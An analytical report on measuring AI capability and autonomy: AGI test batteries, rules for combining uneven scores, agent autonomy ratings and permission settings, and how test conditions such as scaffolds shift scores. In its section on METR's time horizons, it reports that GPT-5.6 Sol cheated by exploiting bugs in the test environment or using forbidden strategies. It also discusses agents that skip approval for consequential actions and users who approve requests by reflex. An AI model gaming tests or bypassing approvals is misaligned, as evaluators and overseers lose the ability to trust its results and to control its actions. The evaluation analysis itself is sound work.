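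Slow economic growth is not conclusive evidence of how much paid work AI can do either. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* predicts double-digit GDP growth from AI, but also describes a "capability overhang", meaning that people use much less of AI's ability than they could. If growth stays low, OpenAI can attribute it to the overhang. *Agents' Last Exam* argues instead that high benchmark scores have not led to more use because most benchmarks do not measure sustained work on real, valuable tasks. GPT-5.5's 6.3% on freelance projects gives this explanation some support, because a client who decided against using the model for those projects would usually have been right.

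A company could make its claim easier to test by naming the tasks its system can do more cheaply than people and predicting how much less employers will spend on wages for those tasks within, say, three years. If spending did not fall by then, the company could no longer blame slow adoption, because it would have allowed for that when it chose the date.

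## Testing breadth and combining uneven scores into one level

GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one test of paid work and 6% on another, but neither score shows which abilities the model lacks. Psychologists study people's abilities with a battery, a set of separate tests of memory, reasoning, vocabulary and so on. Three groups have designed similar batteries for AI. Each gives a list of scores, so anyone who wants a single level has to decide how to combine them.

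### Ten abilities and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory draws on a century of research in which psychologists gave people many different tests and looked at which scores rose and fell together. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

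Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A system that scores 100% matches a well-educated adult and counts as AGI. Within each ability, the system earns points by reaching pass marks, and gets nothing extra for exceeding them. For example, a score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, earns the full 2% for arithmetic, as long as the system hasn't memorised the answers. The 2% for science requires top grades in two of physics, chemistry and biology, on exams that American pupils take for university credit.

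| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

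Memory storage means learning something new and still knowing it later, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday. Memory retrieval means recalling existing knowledge quickly and without making things up.

The human standard consists of pass marks, not scores measured in people who took the whole battery. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything tested, not someone who merely has a degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower. The instructions also vary in precision, and the researchers expect different graders to arrive at different totals.

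The published scores are now old. In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) used the same scores that November. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 running in an agentic harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory.

### Percentiles in ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these faculties.

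Evaluators give the same tasks to a system and to a representative sample of adults. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, which they should report with its uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to measure speed throughout, but don't count it as one of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware.

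Burnell and colleagues have not yet placed a real system in their framework, and the profiles in their paper are of hypothetical ones. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they launched the framework, they announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

One of the hypothetical systems beats the human median in all ten faculties, which few people would manage. If scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. The real share is higher because people who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. Only about one in 100,000 would meet the paper's stricter example, the 99th percentile in all ten.

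### Nine scales rated by experts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The OECD worked with 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts to write nine scales of five levels each. On each scale, Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The experts use their judgment where formal tests do not exist.

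The ratings describe AI as of November 2024. The OECD put language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory at Level 3. It put social interaction, problem solving, metacognition and critical thinking, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence at Level 2. It planned a first update for the start of 2026. Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on a European Commission website, lists keeping the indicators current as a priority for that year.

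Each of the nine ratings describes the best AI of any kind, so no single system has this profile, though a reader could easily mistake it for ChatGPT's. The Level 3 rating for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, while the experts considered language models typical of Level 2. The Level 2 rating for manipulation describes factory robot arms.

The rule for awarding a level also varies. In one chapter, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, but in another, it describes AI at a given level as able to simulate all of them. For language, the experts placed language models on the border between Levels 2 and 3 because they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not learn as they went. The models received a 3 under the "most" rule and would have received a 2 under the "all" rule.

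The nine scales also use different human baselines. Some compare AI with average people and others with experts, a problem the OECD says it wants to fix.

### Jagged profiles

A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. GPT-5 is an example, with full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage.

A system's lowest scores can change quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how something unfamiliar operates without being given instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that in March 2026 people scored 100% and the leading models scored less than 1%. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* has since described the test as solved.

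A single level is useful because it lets people predict abilities they haven't tested. An employer who learns that an applicant can do calculus can safely assume that the applicant will remember a colleague's name the next day. The same assumption fails for GPT-5, which scores 57% overall. Another system could reach the same total by earning 57% of the points for every ability. It would be worse than GPT-5 at mathematics but could learn some new things on the job, and nobody could tell the two systems apart from their totals.

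### What each way of combining scores assumes

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. Its overall score could reasonably be anything from 10 to 82, depending on how much the assessor lets strengths make up for weaknesses.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by ten, so a point gained in any domain fully makes up for a point lost in another. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If one score halves, another has to double to keep this mean the same, and a score of 90 cannot double because the maximum is 100. The harmonic mean, ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals, gives even more weight to low scores. Taking the minimum uses only the lowest score, so higher scores in other domains cannot make up for it.

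The choice also affects which domains a developer has an incentive to improve. The table shows the effect of raising the score in either the weak domain or one of the strong domains by ten points.

| Rule | Nine at 90, one at 10 | Weak domain raised to 20 | One strong domain raised to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 77 | 73 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 67 | 50 |
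| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The written-out criterion for "Competent" instead counts how many tasks a system passes. If the task list covered ten domains equally, a system could fail every task in four of them and still qualify.

The best way to combine scores depends on the claim. If a company can choose which tasks to give the system, it will avoid the system's weak domains, so an average weighted by the amount of work in each domain would be reasonable. In a job that needs several abilities at once, a weakness in one can ruin the result. A claim of generality also implies that the system has no large gaps, which an arithmetic mean can hide.

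Whether strengths make up for weaknesses is partly an empirical question. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers compensate for a model's poor memory storage by giving it all the relevant text each time. They consider this inefficient and brittle, and expected it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Agents have since completed software tasks that take people a week, which suggests that such workarounds work on longer tasks than they expected, at least in software.

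An assessor who averages scores also has to choose weights. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical abilities and gives its ten abilities equal weight, but acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score that gives half its weight to sensing and movement and splits the other half among four cognitive domains. A language model that averaged 80 in the cognitive domains and had no body would score 40 with these weights, but 64 if all five domains counted equally.

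### Fourati's stricter score for GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A system with a 90% total and nothing for memory storage, they say, would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the arithmetic mean. He uses a formula that includes all four rules in the table as special cases:

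M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p becomes more and more negative. Fourati's combined score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, so it does not depend on choosing a single value of p.

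On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The 58% comes from an earlier version of the GPT-5 scores.) A system with full marks in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would score about 36%, while its arithmetic mean would be 90%.

These results depend heavily on how Fourati handles the zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, but he reports 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times larger, the geometric mean would be 31%. The combined score is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22% if the zero were left in place.

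Small errors in the weakest domain matter much more. If graders found that GPT-5 deserved 3 out of 100 for memory storage instead of 0, its geometric mean would be 44%. Fourati also considers an imaginary GPT-6 that scores 30 for memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. The arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%, while the combined score more than doubles, to about 55%. A measure this sensitive to one domain needs a very accurate test of that domain, but the memory score comes from a few pass marks on which graders may disagree.

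Fourati's argument also gives no reason to stop at any particular level of detail. When he takes geometric means within each domain, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, and its score for auditory processing falls from about 60% to almost nothing, because the model scored zero on some of the narrower abilities. If assessors applied the same rule to individual tasks, almost everyone would score zero too.

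Fourati also supports GPT-5's 24% score by noting that it is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, since an easier test would have given a number closer to 58%. His point that an average of 58% can hide a complete failure is more convincing, and Hendrycks and colleagues already agree with it.

### If scores rise together, is one number enough?

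People's abilities are uneven too, but psychologists still find a single intelligence score useful. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so one number, called the general factor, captures much of the difference between them. Scores of AI models on different benchmarks also correlate strongly. If their underlying abilities do too, a single level may lose less information than we would expect from their jagged profile.

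The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is based on this pattern. It combines results from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, though most of the models have taken only a minority of the tests. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. If a is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Fitting the curves to all the results at once gives each model a single capability number, so two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test.

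This is a good way to rank models, but it works less well for justifying a single level, because correlation depends only on how the models compare with each other, not on whether any of them is good enough. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 in mathematics, and 5, 7 and 9 in memory. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one number captures all the differences between the models, even though all three have very poor memories.

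The correlations also come only from existing benchmarks. Developers and researchers have built many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. A weakness that no benchmark covers can't lower the index. Tests with different names may also measure much the same thing, as Desai and colleagues found for reasoning and knowledge.

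The general factor might still predict abilities that nobody has tested, but the scores in *A Definition of AGI* give some evidence that it doesn't. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total score more than doubled, while the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. This compares only two models, and coarse pass marks could have hidden some progress. But the result fits Gregory Lewis's suggestion that people and language models each have their own general factor, and that the two are only loosely related. A strong mathematician can usually remember names because human brains are built alike, but a language model that is good at mathematics may not be able to.

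### Levels give an order but not a distance

Lewis's argument about units also applies to the Epoch index. The index's S-shaped curve assumes, but does not show, that a rise from 27% to 50% is the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit the data about as well and would give different distances between models. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. The numbers are also a convention, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale.

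Lewis compares the problem to the early history of temperature, when thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed about the size of a degree. Better theory eventually resolved that disagreement and may do the same for AI capability.

The relative size of the steps between DeepMind's levels depends on how they are measured. The thresholds for "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" are the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, so the step from Competent to Expert is 40 percentile points and the next is 9. If ability follows a bell curve, the steps are nearly equal, at 1.28 and 1.04 standard deviations. The second step is larger when measured by how many people the system beats for each person who beats it. That ratio rises ninefold, from 1 to 9, and then elevenfold, to 99.

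So a system at Level 3 of 5 is not necessarily 60% of the way to the top, and one with an AGI score of 57% is not necessarily past the halfway point. The OECD explains that its ratings cluster at Levels 2 and 3 because its experts put what AI could already do at the bottom of the scales and what remained difficult at the top. Averaging its nine ratings gives 2.4, which has no clear meaning.

If scores lack equal units, averaging them can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A scores 90 and 30 in two domains, and system B scores 60 and 55. A has the higher average, 60 to 57.5. If the assessor replaces every score with its square root, the order within each domain stays the same, but B now has the higher average, 7.6 to 7.5, and the raw scores give no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

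Setting a pass mark in each domain avoids this problem. If the pass mark is 50 in both domains, B passes and A fails. Taking square roots changes the pass mark to 7.07, but the result is the same. Checking whether a system has reached a pass mark requires only that scores can be put in order, and Lewis accepts that good tests can provide this.

### Publish the profile, set minimums or place by domain

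The simplest alternative to a single level is to publish the whole profile of scores. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this, although they also publish a total. The profile gives users the most information, but it doesn't settle whether a system has reached a level. If a contract or safety rule depends on the answer, someone still has to combine the scores.

Requiring a minimum score in every domain gives a yes-or-no answer and fits the meaning of "general". The OECD suggests Level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level AI. This is a very strict version of the rule because the scales include handling objects and controlling robots, so a language model would fail however intelligent it was.

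Such a rule depends on how the assessor divides up the domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* puts eight of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* into two groups. One combines knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory, and the other combines reasoning, working memory and speed. A simple average of GPT-5's scores is 66% in the first group and 47% in the second. Its lowest score would then be 47%, which would hide its zero in one kind of long-term memory.

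The minimum should also be one that people can meet. Few people are above the median in every faculty, so requiring this of an AI would set a higher standard than "matches a typical person". Under the same assumptions as before, about 30% of people would reach the 25th percentile in all ten faculties, and about 60% would reach the 10th. A minimum between the 10th and 25th percentiles therefore seems fairer than the median for claiming that an AI matches typical people.

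Minimums also require more testing. Spreading 200 tasks evenly over ten domains leaves 20 in each, and a pass rate of 50% on 20 tasks has a 95% interval of about 28% to 72%. With 200 tasks, the interval is about seven points either side, but getting that precision in every domain would take 2,000 tasks in total. Minimums also make it more likely that a good enough system will be rejected by mistake. If each domain's test wrongly fails such a system 5% of the time, independently of the others, the system will fail at least one of ten tests about 40% of the time.

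The last option is to drop the overall level and rate the system separately in each domain, for example as "week-level in software". This suits people who have a particular job in mind. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026, compares the nine OECD ratings with what each occupation requires. It finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that need judgment in context, an understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. An employer could make the same comparison for one system, but would need ratings of that system, because the OECD ratings describe the best AI of every kind.

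For a claim about one product or one job, placement by domain is probably best. A claim of AGI needs a minimum in every domain, because it implies that the system has no large gaps. The written-out criterion for "Competent" could still require passes on more than half of the tasks overall, and also require passes on a smaller share, such as 30%, in each domain. A system that failed every task in four domains would then no longer qualify. Whichever rule the assessor chooses, they should report the full profile with the result so that others can see how a different rule would change the placement.

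## Measuring how independently an agent is set up to act

Test scores measure what a system can do, but not whether it needs approval to do it. As Feng and colleagues argue, developers decide that separately, so the same model may need approval for every step in one product and for none in another.

Products on the market fit this view. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 leading agents. Nearly all of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, yet their autonomy ratings covered all five user roles, from operator to observer.

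*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" differently, defining an agent's autonomy level as the most complex task it can finish without human help above a chosen success rate. Like a time horizon, this measures ability, but in task complexity instead of hours. An employer deciding which tasks to delegate needs to know the agent's ability, while a risk assessor also needs to know whether anyone could stop a mistake.

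OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, separates what the agent can technically do from when it must ask permission. Under one combination of settings, Codex can read files but change nothing, and it never asks for approval. Another combination removes both the technical limits and the approvals, so Codex could delete a database without asking. Because Codex never asks in either case, an assessor has to check the limits as well as the approvals.

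### Reading the code without running the agent

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate an agent by inspecting its scaffold. They look at two attributes that affect the agent's possible impact (actions and environment) and three that affect human oversight.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
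| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container keeps the agent from directly changing the machine it runs on | Access to both the internet and the machine |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, but with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
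| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The inspector searches the code for settings that correspond to these ratings. In AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, one setting controls whether an agent seeks human input always, only at the end, or never. Another caps the number of rounds in a conversation between agents, and an application without a cap gets the highest rating for orchestration. The inspection produces five ratings, which Cihon and colleagues do not combine into a single level.

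Three researchers tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user. The method needs few resources, and it is safe because nobody has to run the agent. It could also work on a large scale, since a program could do much of the searching.

The raters agreed fairly well overall (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only weakly about actions (0.30). Developers can add their own tools to the framework, which makes it harder to work out everything an application can do. Human involvement was also difficult to classify. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that needed a person and others that worked alone. The raters gave Dream Team the highest autonomy rating for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest, perhaps because the person was only a fallback in Dream Team but was the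 main source of input in GraphRAG.

Code inspection also misses behaviour that appears only when the agent runs. Outsiders can rarely inspect the code of commercial products, since 23 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied were fully closed source. If users can choose settings, the code shows which levels of autonomy are possible but not which one a user has chosen.

### Finding the least help an agent needs

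In an assisted evaluation, the agent works on a set of tasks with a user standing by, who can be a person or another AI system. Feng and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If its success rate reaches the threshold T, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts approving or rejecting actions, as at Level 4.
3. If that is not enough, the user also gives feedback and preferences, as at Level 3, and then becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches T.
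4. The evaluator uses a log of the user's involvement to assign the level.

An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds of testing. To save money, the evaluator can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there.

The result depends heavily on the tasks. If each task comes with all the information needed, a capable agent can finish alone and reach Level 5. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, excludes any scenario that an agent could complete identically without a person. Hardly any agent could reach Level 5 on the scenarios that remain. An evaluator therefore needs to sample tasks from the intended use, including some where the user knows something the agent doesn't.

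A more basic problem is that the procedure partly measures ability. A weak agent needs a lot of help to reach T, so it gets a low autonomy level even if its developer has set it up to act without asking anyone. This could make a carelessly designed product look closely supervised. The rubric in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has a similar problem. It scores completed runs from 2 to 5 by how much steering they needed, but it gives every failed run a 1, however much the user intervened.

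Feng and colleagues want to use these evaluations to support autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

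An assisted evaluation measures the least help an agent needs, while a certificate has to show that the agent will not act more independently than its level allows. Passing the evaluation is therefore weak evidence for the certificate. For example, an agent that skips approval for 3% of consequential actions would still have about a 5% chance of asking every time in a test with 100 such actions. A software block on unapproved actions would be stronger evidence, because it does not depend on the agent recognising which actions are consequential.

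### Rating products from their documents

Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 agents that were publicly available, suitable for general tasks and either widely used or made by a major developer. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields about each product from public documents, websites and demos, and another researcher checked every entry. They did not test how the agents behaved.

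The Index used the five user roles to rate autonomy. (Kevin Feng, who helped devise that scale, is also an author of the Index.) Chat assistants that take turns with the user were generally at Levels 1 to 3, and browser agents were at Levels 4 to 5. On business platforms, designing an agent was at Levels 1 to 2, but the finished agents often ran at Levels 3 to 5 because an event such as a new email could start them without anyone present.

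Many products received a range of levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was rated at Levels 1 to 4, depending on its mode. This range describes the product fairly, but it covers four of the five levels, so an assessor can learn very little from it about how a particular company uses Claude Code.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 safety fields. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", only four of which had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

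Some gaps in the documentation affect the autonomy rating directly. Staufer and colleagues placed HubSpot's Breeze at Level 5 when deployed with automatic triggers, but found no documented way to stop it. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch at Level 5. Either Breeze has a switch that the documents don't mention, or its users have less control than even the highest autonomy level requires. Staufer and colleagues invited every company to correct its entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

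### One coding agent under three permission settings

A hypothetical coding agent has one model, one scaffold and three settings. Under "ask every time", it works in a container without internet access, and the user approves every edit and command. Under "ask at the boundary", it works freely inside the container but needs approval for anything outside it. Under "never ask", it runs directly on the user's computer with internet access, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

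An evaluator tests the agent on 100 tasks. Without a user, it completes none of them under "ask every time", because it stops at the first request for approval. It completes 60 under "ask at the boundary" and 84 under "never ask". With a user who answers its requests, it completes 84 under either "ask every time" or "ask at the boundary". With a user who also gives feedback, it completes 92 under any of the three settings.

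| Procedure | Ask every time | Ask at the boundary | Never ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection: actions | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Code inspection: environment | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Code inspection: human in the loop | Lower | Middle | Higher |
| Assisted evaluation, T = 80% | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| Assisted evaluation, T = 90% | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Documentation | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

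Orchestration and observability are the same under all three settings, so the table leaves them out. Code inspection distinguishes the settings most clearly, but it gives no overall level. A rating of the whole product based on its documentation would be "Levels 1 to 5".

When T is 80%, the assisted evaluation treats the first two settings alike because approval is the only help the agent needs in both. It doesn't measure how many requests the user answers, which might be 60 per task in one setting and only one in the other. The documentation rating for "ask every time" is much lower because Feng and colleagues list approval before actions as a control for Level 1. But the agent also does all its own planning, which is more typical of Level 4, so another rater could reasonably disagree.

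Raising the threshold T to 90% puts all three settings at Level 3, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed. To test feedback under "never ask", the evaluator has to add a way for the user to give it, which changes the design being tested. The sample is also too small to show whether the success rate meets either threshold, because the 95% interval for 84 successes in 100 tasks is about 77% to 91%, which includes both.

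*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from T0 to T4 that separates the three settings better. At T2, an agent carries out a task with several steps while a person approves every material action, which fits "ask every time". "Never ask" doesn't meet the conditions for any tier, even T4, which requires software to block actions outside set limits. That would be useful to know, but the label "Level 5" doesn't show it.

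For this agent, an assessor would do best to start with the permissions and technical limits, then run the agent to check that they work. The assisted evaluation is still useful for deciding whether the agent works well enough under those permissions, but its result should not replace a description of the permissions.

### When the settings change

The Index's entry for Claude Code describes the product at the end of 2025, when users had to approve edits and commands by default. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in a mode where a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews actions. The company changed the product's usual level of autonomy less than eight months after the Index's cut-off date.

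A product may not have a single default. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the starting mode depends on the software version, how the user runs the program and the organisation's settings. Users can also change modes during a session.

One reply is to rate each deployment instead of the product. Hsu and colleagues rate a particular combination of model, tools, permissions and environment, and give the rating an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it. A company that prevents its staff from selecting "never ask" could then claim a lower level than the product as sold, because a certificate for the product would have to cover the most permissive setting available.

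Feng and colleagues would also require a new certificate after a change to the agent or its environment, with a faster review for minor updates. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, goes further by making permissions depend on current evidence. An agent earns a level for one class of tasks by meeting set standards, and loses it automatically if later tests or usage records show that its work has got worse. This would quickly deal with a bad model update, but only if the tests detect the problem.

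### When users approve without reading

Requiring approval limits an agent only if the user sometimes rejects a request for good reason. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% rejected it. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic reviewer, so the figure may not apply to ordinary users. Still, an agent set to ask every time may in practice be almost as independent as one set to never ask.

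Hsu and colleagues would reject a claimed autonomy tier if the approval records showed that people were approving requests by reflex. An assisted evaluation could test for this by including requests that the user ought to refuse. It would have to count harmful actions prevented as well as tasks completed, because in the example above a user who approved everything would get the same 84% success rate as a careful one.

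Automatic review makes the levels harder to interpret, because a higher level means less involvement by the user but not necessarily more risk. In Anthropic's study, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the original request, so a separate AI reviewer does not count as the user. Replacing an inattentive user with this reviewer would therefore raise the agent's autonomy level while blocking more dangerous actions.

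### When documents describe only what the developer intended

A manual may describe an approval step that a customer has switched off or that doesn't work. The driving levels in J3016 are also based on design intent, but a car owner usually can't reconfigure the car as freely as a company can reconfigure an agent. Documents are still worth collecting because they are often the only evidence outsiders have about a closed product, and testers can check the specific claims in them.

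Hsu and colleagues propose labelling ratings by the strength of their evidence. A rating is "asserted" if it rests on the institution's own records, "validated" once the institution has tested the agent in its own environment, and "verified" once a qualified independent assessor has run the same tests. Under this scheme, a control that appears in the documents but not in the running system doesn't count as limiting the agent. None of the 30 ratings in the Index would rank above "asserted".

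## How test conditions change the score

Even a qualified independent assessor has to choose test conditions, and those choices can change a model's placement by more than one level. In June 2026, METR calculated three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of runs. In September, the non-profit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on one set of puzzle games and got 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. A placement therefore describes a model under particular conditions and means little unless those conditions are stated.

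### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran Sol, an OpenAI model, on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol's measured time horizon depends on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

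| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. In working time, the first horizon is about a day and a half, the second nearly two weeks and the third almost seven weeks.

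How an assessor counts cheating can greatly change the score. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if the assessor counts cheating as failure, 57% if the assessor leaves those runs out, and 70% if the assessor counts cheating as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first method and within it under the other two.

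Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. A model probably cheats more when the honest solution is hard, so the assumption is likely to overstate its ability. Excluding the runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

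Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone deciding whether to delegate work, because a cheating run doesn't deliver what they asked for. But it can understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. I would still count cheating as failure for a level claim and report the cheating rate alongside. An assessor looking for dangerous abilities has more reason to worry about the understatement, and METR relied partly on other evidence for its safety judgment.

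Even under the cautious rule of using the lower end of the interval, Sol's level depends on how the assessor treats detected cheating. Sol would be hour-level with a lower end of 5 hours and day-level with one of 13. The intervals allow for chance variation in the tasks and runs, but not for this choice. They also can't correct for cheating that METR failed to detect, which would count as success under all three treatments. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might get a different horizon from the same model.

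### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 test is a set of two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not the share of games it won. The baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two scaffolds. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarizes a long conversation.

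OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the problem with the standard harness in July, after Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

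| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
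| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. On games it solved with both, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and were 3.66 times as fast.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used scores from different harnesses. OpenAI had listed both scores in its launch table, alongside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and disclosed Astra's different harness in a footnote. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score and twice that of Opus 5.

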